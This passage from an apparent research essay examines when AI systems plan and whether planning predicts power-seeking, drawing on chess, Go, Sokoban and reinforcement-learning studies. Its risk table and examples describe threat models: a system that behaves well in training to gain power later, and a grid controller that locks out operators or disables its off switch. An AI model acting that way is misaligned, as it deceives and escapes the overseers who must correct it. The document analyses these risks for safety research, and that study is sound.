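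It also matters whether the objective rules out certain means as well as favouring certain ends. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives the example of a sprinter who wants the gold medal but wouldn't poison the other runners, even if nobody would find out. Garfinkel suggested that people rarely even consider murder, perhaps because upbringing has successfully reinforced the rule against it. Carlsmith replied that murder usually wouldn't help people get what they want, so they lose little by ignoring the option. He expects people to consider it much more often where violence is common and murder is useful. If he is right, a rule against seizing power would be hardest to maintain in a system that had a lot to gain from breaking it, unless its objective made seizing power unattractive.

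A last difference is whether the system acts or only advises. Ngo thought that systems trained mainly to predict the world might lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. His example was a system that proves theorems far better than people can but has no goals about the real world. Yudkowsky answered that every output has effects in the world, whatever the developers call the task. They agreed that training on mathematics alone might be fairly safe up to some level of ability, but disagreed about how high that level is. Yudkowsky thought that the skills needed for very advanced science and for taking over the world have too much in common to separate, like the skills needed to drive red cars and blue ones.

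Carlsmith's distinction differs from both because it depends on whether a system chooses its answers to promote an objective. Limiting a system to advice therefore helps in two ways. The system may never acquire an objective of its own, and if it does, people still have a chance to reject its advice. The second protection is weak if the advice is too complicated for anyone to check.

The table sets out what each argument requires.

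| Risk argument | Simulation-guided choice | Thinking-time criterion | Lasting-improvement criterion | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planner seeks power as a means to its goal | Yes | No | No | Strategic awareness, and an objective that power would serve |
| Someone makes a system more capable by changing one setting | Usually | Yes | No | Access to the setting, and a model that covers more than a game |
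| A system changes its policy without new data | Yes | No | Yes | Simulations that bear on the real world |
| A system behaves well in training to gain power later | Yes | No | No | Understanding of its own training, a goal that outlasts the episode, and a belief that good behaviour will bring power |
| A system repeats a habit of taking control | No | No | No | Reward for the habit in training |

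(The second row has "usually" because extra computing time can sometimes improve an answer without any simulation of outcomes, for instance by averaging many guesses.)

### Whether loose planning is enough to predict power-seeking

Much in the table depends on simulation-guided choice, the vaguest of the three criteria. Garfinkel complained that if AlphaGo plans both with and without its search, he no longer understands what distinction the word "plan" is supposed to make or why it matters.

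Carlsmith lists a similar problem among the most likely ways his own argument could mislead. People might use a weak concept of planning at one point and a strong one at another. For example, researchers might find that a Go network takes account of its opponent's next reply and reasonably conclude that networks plan. Someone might then conclude that a network running a company would work out that it should disable its off switch, which would require looking much further ahead than one reply.

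Carlsmith counts only systems whose planning is close enough to a person's to justify the same predictions. That excludes systems with too little planning, but it also makes the prediction that the remaining systems will seek power partly true by definition. If a system didn't seek power when power would clearly help, someone could always say that it hadn't really been planning. The question is then which systems meet the definition, and finding some simulation inside a network isn't enough to show that a system does.

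Loose planning supports predictions about a system's behavior, but only as far as its simulations reach. If a Go network looks two moves ahead, we can predict that it will avoid traps two moves deep, but we can't predict that it will avoid traps ten moves deep. If the grid system simulates only the next ten minutes, we can't expect it to lock out operators who are coming tomorrow. The power-seeking argument requires simulations that include people, their likely reactions, and enough time for power to be useful.

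A system may also plan towards different things in different circumstances. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes an ant with a parasite that makes it climb a blade of grass every night. A grazing animal may then eat the ant, which helps the parasite complete its life cycle. The ant otherwise looks for food and mates as usual. Assuming that the ant is trying to survive predicts its behaviour well for part of the day but badly over the whole day. Carlsmith's definition allows for systems that plan only some of the time, so predictions based on their planning should be limited to those times.

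Researchers might try to settle the matter by observing what a system does or by looking for goals in its internal states. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) identifies technical and conceptual problems with formalising goals for either purpose. The two methods are probably most useful together. Internal evidence can suggest how far ahead the system simulates, and changing its circumstances can show whether its choices depend on those simulations.

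Someone could reasonably say that a trained model is just a policy that gets high reward in training, and refuse to predict what it will do elsewhere. Carlsmith says that arguments about instrumental convergence require attributing real strategic reasoning to the model, and he doesn't claim that this is always justified. He told Garfinkel that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicted its behaviour as though it were a very big human would probably go wrong in many cases.

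This is a good objection to predicting power-seeking from any sign of planning, but it gives no reason to think that loose planners are safe. People do many things out of habit or on impulse, such as taking a cookie without deciding to, and their goals are often hard to separate from their skills and beliefs. They can still work out how to do new tasks, and some use that ability to gain power.

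## What makes planning worth its cost in a task

Carlsmith asked what kinds of planning different tasks require, which is easier to answer for a small task than for running a company. Yudkowsky and Soares compare memorised routes with a street map, and a small version of their comparison shows how much storage and how many lookups each needs. Suppose a driver works in a town with 20 places and two one-way roads out of each, all equally long. A map of the town has 40 entries, one for each road. The driver can find a route by tracing the roads on the map outwards from the starting point, looking at 40 at most. The driver could instead carry a table giving the best next step for every pair of start and goal. The table would need 20 × 19 = 380 entries, but using it takes only one lookup at each place.

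At this size the table is a reasonable choice. It is nearly ten times as long as the map, but it saves some thinking on every trip. Suppose, though, that any of 10 roads may be blocked on a given day. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of open and blocked roads, so a full table needs 1,024 × 380 = 389,120 entries. A planner needs only the map and a list of today's blocked roads, at most 50 entries in total. Each additional road that might be blocked doubles the table but adds at most one entry to the list.

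Planning is still a waste of effort in some versions of this job. A driver who only goes to the station needs 19 entries while the roads are open. If the same roads stay blocked for a month, the driver can work out all 380 best steps on the first day and look them up after that, which would meet the lasting-improvement criterion. But if the blocked roads change every morning, the stored answers soon go out of date.

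Counting entries also exaggerates the case for planning, because a trained network doesn't have to store each response separately. Most closures don't affect most trips, so a network might learn a much shorter rule that is nearly always right. How much shorter the rule can be depends on whether the best responses follow a pattern the network can learn.

### Simple rules with complicated best responses

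Sometimes they don't follow a pattern that is easy for a network to represent. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an environment with very simple rules in which the best policy is extremely complicated. The state $s$ is a number from 0 up to 1, and an agent has two actions:

$$f(s,0) = 2s \bmod 1, \qquad f(s,1) = \left(2s + 2^{-H}\right) \bmod 1$$

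Both actions double the number and drop the integer part. Action 1 also adds a tiny amount. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the number is at least one half, and a small penalty whenever it uses action 1. $H$ is the horizon, roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still matter.

The environment is easier to understand in binary, where doubling a number moves all its digits one place to the left. The reward depends on the first digit, and action 1 can turn a 0 in place $H$ into a 1. For example, suppose $H = 4$ and the number is 0.10110. Action 0 produces 0.0110, and action 1 produces 0.0111. The extra 1 becomes the first digit three steps later and earns a reward. The best policy is therefore to take action 1 whenever digit $H+1$ is 0.

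As $s$ varies, this policy switches back and forth so often that it has $2^{H+1}$ separate pieces (2,048 for a horizon of 10), while the rule for each action has at most three. Dong and colleagues prove that, for long horizons, a network with a fixed number of layers can't get even 92 percent of the best possible reward unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in $H$.

A planner avoids this problem by applying the simple rules repeatedly. It can look $k$ steps ahead and then use a stored estimate of the rewards after that, and the estimate needs only about $1/2^k$ as many pieces. With a horizon of 10, looking four steps ahead reduces 2,048 pieces to 128. But a planner that tries every sequence of actions has to check 2⁴ = 16 of them, so it saves storage by doing correspondingly more computation.

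The result depends on how the network receives the number. "Check the eleventh binary digit" is a very short rule, and a network that received the digits separately could learn it without planning. But Dong and colleagues also found similar gaps in randomly generated environments. Of 1,000 environments with rules of at most four pieces and a horizon of 10, 8.6 percent had best policies with more than 100 pieces. When they generated rules that fluctuated more, 68.7 percent had best policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

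They trained a standard model-free system on a task from the second group whose best policy had 765 pieces. Its reward stayed well below the best possible, even with 16,384 hidden units and a million practice runs. When they added a planner that used learned rules to look three steps ahead, the combination came close to the best possible reward.

The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Looking four steps ahead clearly helped a simulated humanoid robot, but did little in simpler environments. Dong and colleagues also tried several harder robot tasks, and in each one a large enough network could represent a policy as good as the best known one. Planning helped the system learn from less experience in those tasks, but the advantage disappeared after enough training. Sometimes the rules of an environment are also more complicated than a good policy for acting in it, since a robot that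 has to cross a room doesn't need to predict the pattern of shadows on the wall.

*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) extends the theoretical result to a broad class of environments. It also found that, for simulated robots, networks approximated the rules and rewards more accurately than the long-term values of actions. This makes it plausible that rules are often easier to learn than best responses, but it doesn't show that best responses are too hard to learn.

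### Work that has to happen in sequence

A network with about $H$ layers could represent the long-term values in the binary environment by applying the rules once per layer. Dong and colleagues tried a design of this kind and found it hard to train even on a toy problem. Still, the number of layers matters because such a network is possible, as Garfinkel argued when he doubted that a network could do much planning in a single forward pass.

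Theorists have made his point more exact for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer gains, for an input of length $n$, by writing intermediate steps before it answers.

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
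| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at most |
| About $n$ | Any process that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads the input |
| About $n^2$ | Whether a route exists between two places on a map of one-way roads |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

So a transformer of fixed depth can't tell whether the driver can get from one place to another on maps of every size, unless it writes down intermediate steps. These limits rest on standard conjectures in complexity theory, and the positive results use slightly idealised transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

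The limits are less severe in practice than they sound, because they concern exact answers on inputs of unlimited size. A transformer with enough layers could handle every map of 20 places. The number of layers needed also grows slowly with the input size $n$. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal show that a depth proportional to $\log n$ is enough to decide whether a route exists. To see why, suppose a network first finds all the places within one road of each other, then combines these results to find the places within two roads, then four, then eight. Five rounds are enough for 20 places, and ten for 1,000. A network can therefore do most of the work of finding a route in parallel instead of through a long sequence of steps.

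Some problems probably don't allow this shortcut. Working out everything that follows from a long list of if–then rules is a standard example, since each conclusion may depend on the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can solve this problem with polynomially many written steps. For tasks like this, a system needs more computing time as the problem gets bigger, however well it has been trained. This is close to the thinking-time criterion and is probably the best theoretical reason to expect useful systems to meet it.

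But sequential work isn't necessarily planning. Someone tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups has to update its position after every swap, but never has to choose anything. The theorems show when a system needs many steps in a row, but not that it will use those steps to compare actions.

The amount of work a model can do without writing also depends on its design. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this by the length of the longest computation a model can do without intermediate steps that people can interpret. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 for one of Google's Gemma 4 models on very long inputs. For DiffusionGemma, a related model that refines its text over repeated passes, the bound is 608,016 if people can't interpret what it carries from one pass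 to the next, and 23,571 if they can. These bounds don't show how many moves a model can look ahead, because a single move might take many computational steps and a model may use far fewer steps than its design allows.

### What a system with many goals has to know

A system can't plan a route without something like a map. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned something like one. They assume that:

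- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions;
- the rules of the environment don't change;
- the agent can observe the state fully;
- it is possible to get from any state to any other.

The agent can be of any design, and the proof doesn't assume that it reasons or plans. It receives a goal that consists of up to $n$ subgoals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a list of repairs or find an engineer. For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. (The proof itself uses only $n$ of these goals.)

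Under these assumptions, an observer can work out the rules of the agent's environment by watching its choices. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a door sticks, and gives a robot two ways to succeed. The robot can press a green button and then push the door 100 times with at most 20 failures, or press a red button and then push it 100 times with more than 20 failures. A competent robot presses the button that gives it the better chance of success. The researcher then varies the threshold of 20, and the point where the robot switches buttons shows roughly how often the door sticks.

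If the true probability of some result is $P$, the estimate $\hat P$ recovered in this way satisfies

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a result has a probability of 0.5, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, which does 90% as well as the best possible agent, gives that probability to within about 0.07 if it can handle 101 subgoals. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which does only a tenth as well as the best possible agent, gives about the same accuracy if it can handle 1,001 subgoals. Even an agent that usually fails therefore needs an accurate model to handle long goals.

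Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the rules with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. An agent that only has to achieve goals its next action can complete needs to know which action is best, but not how likely each outcome is. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about those probabilities. World models become necessary when goals take several steps.

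The theorem is less informative about strategic awareness, partly because its bound is loose for rare events. If a result has a probability of 0.001, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and 101 subgoals could misestimate that probability by about 0.005, so it might not know that the result is possible. An operator's decision to switch the system off could be that rare. The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which excludes anything permanent, such as a shutdown that nobody reverses. Real systems also rarely observe everything. Richens and colleagues weren't sure what an agent would have to learn about the parts it can't see, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that case.

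Most importantly, a system can have a world model without planning with it, as Richens and colleagues say. In the town's table of 380 best steps, the entry for getting from the bakery to the bank is "bank" if a road connects them directly, and some other place if not. Anyone with the table can therefore reconstruct the whole map. But a driver who uses the table only looks up entries and never imagines a route. The driver's policy contains a world model in the theorem's sense, but it doesn't meet even the loosest criterion for planning.

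The theorem shows that a system must learn how its environment works to pursue many different long goals competently. It doesn't show whether the system uses that knowledge to simulate outcomes, and training will encourage simulation only if it leads to better results.

### When planning pays for people

It is surprisingly easy to design a task in which planning looks useful but doesn't increase the reward. Psychologists have long used a game called the two-step task to measure how much people plan. In the version used in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016), a player chooses between two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70 percent of the time and to the other planet 30 percent of the time. On each planet, the player chooses between two aliens, and each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly between 25 and 75 percent.

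Suppose a ship flies to the planet it visits less often, and the player finds treasure there. A player who relies on habit will tend to choose the same ship again because it led to a reward, while a player who plans will tend to choose the other ship because it is more likely to go to that planet. The game therefore distinguishes planning from habit quite well. But when Kool and colleagues simulated players with different mixtures of the two strategies, planning made almost no difference to how much treasure they collected.

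They found five reasons for this and changed the game to remove them.

| Change to the game | Why it makes planning more valuable |
|---|---|
| Wider range of rewards | Choosing the wrong planet costs more |
| Faster changes in rewards | Habits don't have time to catch up |
| Ships that always reach the same planet | The player gets what they planned for |
| One alien on each planet instead of two | The choice of planet matters more |
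| Points that show exactly what an alien is worth | One visit is enough to update the plan |

The new game also had two pairs of ships, each with one ship for each planet. A planner who learned that a planet had become valuable could use that knowledge whichever pair appeared next, while a habit learned with one pair didn't carry over to the other.

In simulations of all 32 combinations, no single change did much to strengthen the relationship between planning and reward, but all five together made it about 230 times as strong. Making rewards change faster helped only up to a point, because when they changed too quickly, what a player had just learned was no longer true.

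Kool and colleagues then recruited 406 people online, had each of them play 125 rounds of either the old game or the new one, and analysed the results of 381. They estimated how much each person planned on a scale from 0 (all habit) to 1 (all planning). The median was 0.27 in the old game and 0.48 in the new one. The correlation between planning and reward was 0.55 in the new game but only 0.10 in the old one, too small to distinguish from chance. In the new game, the predicted reward rose from 0.58 for someone who never planned to 1.25 for someone who always did. They report this as a 215 percent increase, but it is about 115 percent. In the old game, the predicted reward hardly changed.

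People seem to have planned more when planning earned them more, but Kool and colleagues mention other explanations. The new game had predictable ships and could take points away, and either might have made people think harder without weighing the effort against the reward. The simulations are more useful for predicting what training will produce. Reward can only select for planning if planners get more of it, and in the old game they didn't. Training a system on that game would have done little to make it a planner, even though the game has two stages, uncertain outcomes and a causal structure that a planner could use.

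### Landscapes where planning beats habit

Mugan and MacIver (2020) asked a similar question about animals in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*. They simulated a prey animal trying to cross a 15-by-15 grid while a predator chased it. The predator was about 1.5 times as fast as the prey but moved randomly a quarter of the time.

Prey that planned used a tree search over its own moves and the predator's likely responses, examining up to 5,000 states before each move. This let it look about six moves ahead on a journey of at least 14 moves. Prey that relied on habit picked a complete route from those that had worked for the planner before, favoring the ones with the best record, and followed it to the end whatever the predator did.

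In an open grid representing water, the prey survived more often when it could see further, and planning helped more. But habit did about as well as the most extensive planning at every visual range. The safest route was nearly always along the edge, so the prey could learn it once instead of planning each time.

Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles to represent land, with 20 random landscapes at each of 10 levels of clutter. Planning beat habit only at the middle levels, where, by the paper's formula, obstacles covered roughly 8 to 15 percent of the cells. With fewer obstacles, the prey had nowhere to hide, and with many more, it had few routes to choose from. At the middle levels, it had several possible escape routes, and which one worked depended on what the predator did. In the landscapes with the most varied escape routes, planning lost its advantage when Mugan and MacIver limited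 the prey's view to between one and five cells, because the prey often didn't know where the predator was.

They suggest this could help explain why planning evolved in some land animals. Moving from water to land increased visual range about a hundredfold, and savannas have a similar mixture of open and covered ground. This explanation is speculative, though the simulations make it plausible.

The comparison probably overstates the value of planning for AI. The habitual prey ran along a memorised route even when the predator was in front of it, but a trained policy can respond to what it observes at every step without simulating anything, as AlphaGo may do when it plays without search. The results from the middle landscapes show that the prey had to react to the predator, but not that it had to imagine the predator's next moves. The planning prey also started with a complete map and an accurate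 model of the predator's behaviour, and a system in a new environment would have neither.

Even where planning helped, the prey didn't have to do it all the time. Mugan and MacIver tested prey that followed habits in poorly connected areas and planned only when it entered or moved through well-connected ones. Its survival rate did not differ significantly from that of prey that always planned. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) reports a similar result for agents built on language models. On each task, planning at some intermediate frequency worked better than planning before every action or never planning. More planning takes more computation, and an agent that keeps revising its plan can become unstable.

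A task can therefore reward planning without rewarding a system that plans constantly. The theory and the experiments support a more specific list than Carlsmith's "complicated, new situations", and the five changes to the spaceship game suggest that several of these features have to be present together. Planning is more likely to be worth its cost when:

- goals and circumstances combine in too many ways to learn each response separately, but follow fairly simple rules, as in routing deliveries around daily road closures;
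- the best responses have no pattern that a network could learn instead (networks that play chess well without search show that even complicated games can have one);
- important results arrive several steps after the action that causes them, as when a company builds a factory;
- the number of steps that depend on each other grows with the size of the problem, as in a long chain of deductions;
- circumstances change too quickly for habits to keep up, but not so quickly that predictions are useless;
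- the options differ a lot in value, and actions usually have the effects that the planner expects;
- the system can observe whatever its predictions depend on, such as the position of a predator or the prices of a competitor;
- there is time to think before acting, and mistakes cost more than the thinking.

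## How far training can replace search

A system can do well at a task that rewards planning without planning when it acts, if it has already learned the answers during training. Chess and Go reward looking ahead about as much as any task does, yet networks trained on the results of search now play both games well without searching. Researchers have measured how much of a planner's ability this training reproduces and what it requires.

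### How a network learns from a search

*Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022) contrasts amortisation with direct optimisation, in which a system works out its response to each situation as it arises, as tree search does. Amortisation needs a large set of solved cases to learn from. Producing these takes a lot of work, but that work is spread over every later use.

AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, produces its own solved cases. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the example of a network that at first prefers a move that wins a pawn, until search finds that the opponent has a dangerous reply. To put made-up numbers on this, suppose the network gives 60 percent to capturing the pawn, 25 percent to a safer move and 15 percent to a third. The search begins by mostly exploring the capture, finds the reply, and moves on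 to the safer option. Of 800 simulations, 160 end up going through the capture, 560 through the safer move and 80 through the third. These counts become the target probabilities $\pi$ of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. As in AlphaGo Zero, training pulls the network's own probabilities $p$ towards them by reducing

$$-\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

This is about 1.26 for the network's first guess, and it would be 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly.

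*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that what the search learns about one position doesn't carry over to others. The network does generalize across positions, so after enough training it should avoid captures that it once needed search to foresee. Later searches then start from better guesses and find things that earlier ones missed. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes the network as an apprentice that imitates an expert, the tree search, which in turn improves by using the apprentice's intuitions.

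Braun ran this cycle for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, using an estimated 100 billion simulations. The finished network had a rating of 1,658 without search. With search, it reached about 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. So the network had learned a lot from the searches in training, but much less than a new search could still add. The network was small, with 6.32 million parameters (weights), and bigger ones learn more.

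### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used a much bigger network and a stronger teacher in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken about 24 years to compute without parallel processing. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To choose a move, their program plays the legal move that the network rates highest, without exploring the possible replies.

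The network can't have played from memory alone, because almost every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions had appeared in training.

In fast games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues' network reached a rating of 2,895 against people but only 2,299 against other programs. They suggest that people resign lost positions where programs would play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They call its play against people grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" because nobody has tested such networks in slow games. That seems fair, because slow games give human opponents more time to search.

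Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method.

| Player | Best rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2,299 | Not tested |
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 (400 simulations per move) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 (400 simulations per move) |
| Stockfish 16 | Not tested | 2,711 (settings used for the training data) |

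The network finished about 400 points below its teacher, so the teacher would score roughly 90 percent in a match between them. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a 100 percent chance of winning, however many moves it took, and it had no record of its earlier choices, so it sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or lost. Ruoss and colleagues got around this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network gave each of its top five moves a chance of winning above 99 percent, so the Lichess ratings reflect a little help from search.

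When Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of a smaller network while keeping the number of parameters fixed, adding layers stopped helping at around 16. More layers might let a network carry out more steps of a search internally, so this result is evidence against long internal searches. The evidence is weak because the deeper networks also had to be narrower.

Newer networks play better without search than earlier ones did. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer designed around the geometry of the chessboard. It reached a rating of 2,374 with a single forward pass, compared with 2,299 for Ruoss and colleagues' network on the same scale, and used less than 2 percent as much computation per move. Good training can also help more than a modest search. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that one chess network gained about 310 points from its own search but took 30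 times as long per move, and that two other networks still beat it with one forward pass each. The strongest programs still search, though. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, on a list that isn't directly comparable with the tournament above.

Part of the remaining gap may come from imitation itself. Miłosz and colleagues point out that a search spreads its simulations over the moves worth checking, and this spread is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't check. The training games also come from a player with search, so a network playing without it reaches positions it rarely saw in training. They continued training a network of Monroe and colleagues' type by having it play against itself without search and rewarding wins. Its accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent on puzzles and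 from 77 to 81 percent on checkmates in four moves, while its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly. The run was too short to show the limit of this training.

Networks trained by imitation also play worse when the game changes. For *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a network to copy Stockfish's moves and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in ordinary chess, fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, and last in Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. It nearly always made legal moves, so it had learned the rules better than how to use them in a new setting. A shuffled start affects Stockfish less because it searches from whatever position it gets. Against opponents on Lichess, however, the network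 did about equally well in ordinary chess and Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect this is because people also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings.

### The exchange rate between training and search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9-by-9 board, ten times as much computing in training could replace about 15 times as much computing in search, with no loss of strength, until the program looked at only one position per move. If $T$ is the computing used in training and $S$ the computing used to search for each move, programs of equal strength roughly follow

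$$S \propto T^{-1.18}$$

because $10^{1.18}$ is about 15. A hundred times as much training therefore replaces about 225 times as much search.

Replacing search with training saves compute overall only if people use the system enough. Suppose the original training takes as much compute as searching for a million moves. Training ten times as much then takes the compute of nine million more searches, and each later move saves 14/15 of a search, so the savings exceed the extra training after about 9.6 million moves. A program that plays online all day could make that many moves, but a system that makes a few hundred decisions a year would never reach that number.

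Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. He explains that training has to cover every position at once, a difference Hubinger and colleagues also pointed out. The participant who told Garfinkel that search doesn't add that much cited Jones's exchange rate between training and search as support.

Jones's Hex results are good evidence that training can replace some search in small board games. The best networks played 9-by-9 Hex about as well as a program that plays perfectly, a level nobody has reached in chess or Go. The training needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold with each increase in board size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that strength grows just as predictably with training in Connect Four and Pentago, which are also board games. Jones's networks learned from a tree search at every step of training, so training them longer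 also meant more planning.

### Removing the planner from MuZero

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied planning during training separately from planning afterwards. They removed search from different parts of MuZero and tested it on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, small-board Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the table, an untrained network scores 0 and the full program scores 100.

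| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to compute what the network should learn) | 46.7 |
| Only to compute what the network should learn | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both purposes during training, but not afterwards | 90.3 |
| During training and afterwards | 100 |

Search mainly helped MuZero learn. MuZero kept most of its ability when search was removed after training, but lost more than half of it if it had never had the full search. Looking two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable results, even in Go and Sokoban. Search after training made a big difference in only two tasks, Go and swinging a jointed arm upright.

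Hamrick and colleagues had also expected planning to help in unfamiliar situations, but their results show that more search doesn't always improve a decision, even in a system built to plan. They trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a game like Pac-Man and tested it on new ones. Searching with its learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but beyond that the scores fell sharply as errors in the model accumulated. A perfect simulator helped more, but MuZero still scored far below what it would have with direct training on the new mazes. The search relied on the network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and the network's evaluations hadn't adapted to the new mazes.

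### Reasoning models that write less

Language models that write a chain of thought use extra computation on each problem, much as a search does, and training can make them write less. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model used on a set of competition mathematics problems by 78 percent while increasing its accuracy. *TRiMS* (2026) reports a cut of over 80 percent with accuracy at least as good. The method in *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) shortened answers by 28 to 40 percent but lowered accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that used less than half as many tokens as four others, though only on problems that all five could solve.

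Much of the reduction in models' written reasoning probably isn't amortisation. Wu and colleagues found that, during training, models increasingly write unnecessary reasoning for trivial questions, and a model can cut this waste without doing more work internally. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) provides a better example of amortisation. It finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra handles elementary steps internally and writes out only the crucial ones.

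There also seems to be a limit to how much training can shorten reasoning. *Hint Tuning* (2026) cut tokens by 24 to 66 percent, but kept the full reasoning for problems that a model without such reasoning failed even with substantial hints. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured the length of tasks that models can complete without written reasoning, based on how long the tasks take people. That length has been doubling only about half as fast as an earlier estimate for software tasks with written reasoning. Redwood Research attributes most gains in ability since GPT-4 to written reasoning, not to more reasoning within a forward pass. Training can therefore shorten the reasoning on problems that models already solve, but progress on harder problems still depends heavily on more written reasoning.

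### Where the planning went

A network that plays well without a search program might still look ahead inside its layers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that Leela's network does. Even a network that never looks ahead may owe its skill to a planner. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from Stockfish, and Monroe and colleagues trained theirs on games in which Leela searched 600 positions per move. Miłosz and colleagues used no search in their extra training, but they started from a network that had learned from a search program. In these cases amortisation moved the planning to an earlier stage.

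Training a network on the results of a search matters for the risk argument because the network could learn strategies that only a planner would have found. Suppose developers train the electrical grid system this way, and the search finds in simulation that locking out the operators keeps town A supplied. The network could learn to lock them out as its first guess, without planning anything after deployment. The developers would at least have a chance to notice the strategy in the training data.

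*Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* argues that amortised systems are probably safer because they can only generalise from their training, whereas a direct optimiser with enough computing power can behave completely differently from how it behaved before. This argument is reasonable, although the post concedes that a direct optimiser might form inside a trained network. A more practical problem is that someone can add search back to an amortised system. For Braun's network, this requires only the weights, the rules of chess and a search program. Real-world tasks would also require a good enough model of the world.

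Amortisation works best for tasks that stay the same, come up very often and take little compute to simulate. Chess meets all three conditions, and directing robots around a warehouse might too. The range of situations covered in training has to stay the same, but individual situations don't have to repeat. For example, different roads may be closed each morning, but a developer can simulate millions of combinations of closures in advance, and a network trained on them could handle tomorrow's.

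Training is poorly suited to replacing search when a company builds a factory in a new country, because there are few earlier cases to learn from, no fast and accurate simulator, and laws and competitors that change. These conditions also make planning hard, as MuZero's maze results suggest, but a planner only has to be right about this one factory. The post on amortisation predicts that future systems will combine the two methods, with learned judgement suggesting a few options and some search comparing them. People seem to work this way too, relying on habit for familiar tasks and planning for new ones. In a company, training could probably replace search for work that recurs constantly, such as checking invoices, and would be least able to replace it for one-off decisions.

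## Whether game-playing networks learn to plan without being built to

A chess network trained to copy a search program may get its skill from that program's planning. A network trained only on reward has no planner to copy, so if it plans, it must have developed that ability during training. Researchers have looked for such planning most closely in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

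### A puzzle that one push can ruin

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets, but can't pull them. If a box goes into a corner that isn't a target, it is stuck and the level is lost. Some mistakes take longer to notice. A player who pushes a box against an unbroken outer wall can then only slide it along that wall. If no target lies along the wall, the player has already lost, even though dozens of moves may remain.

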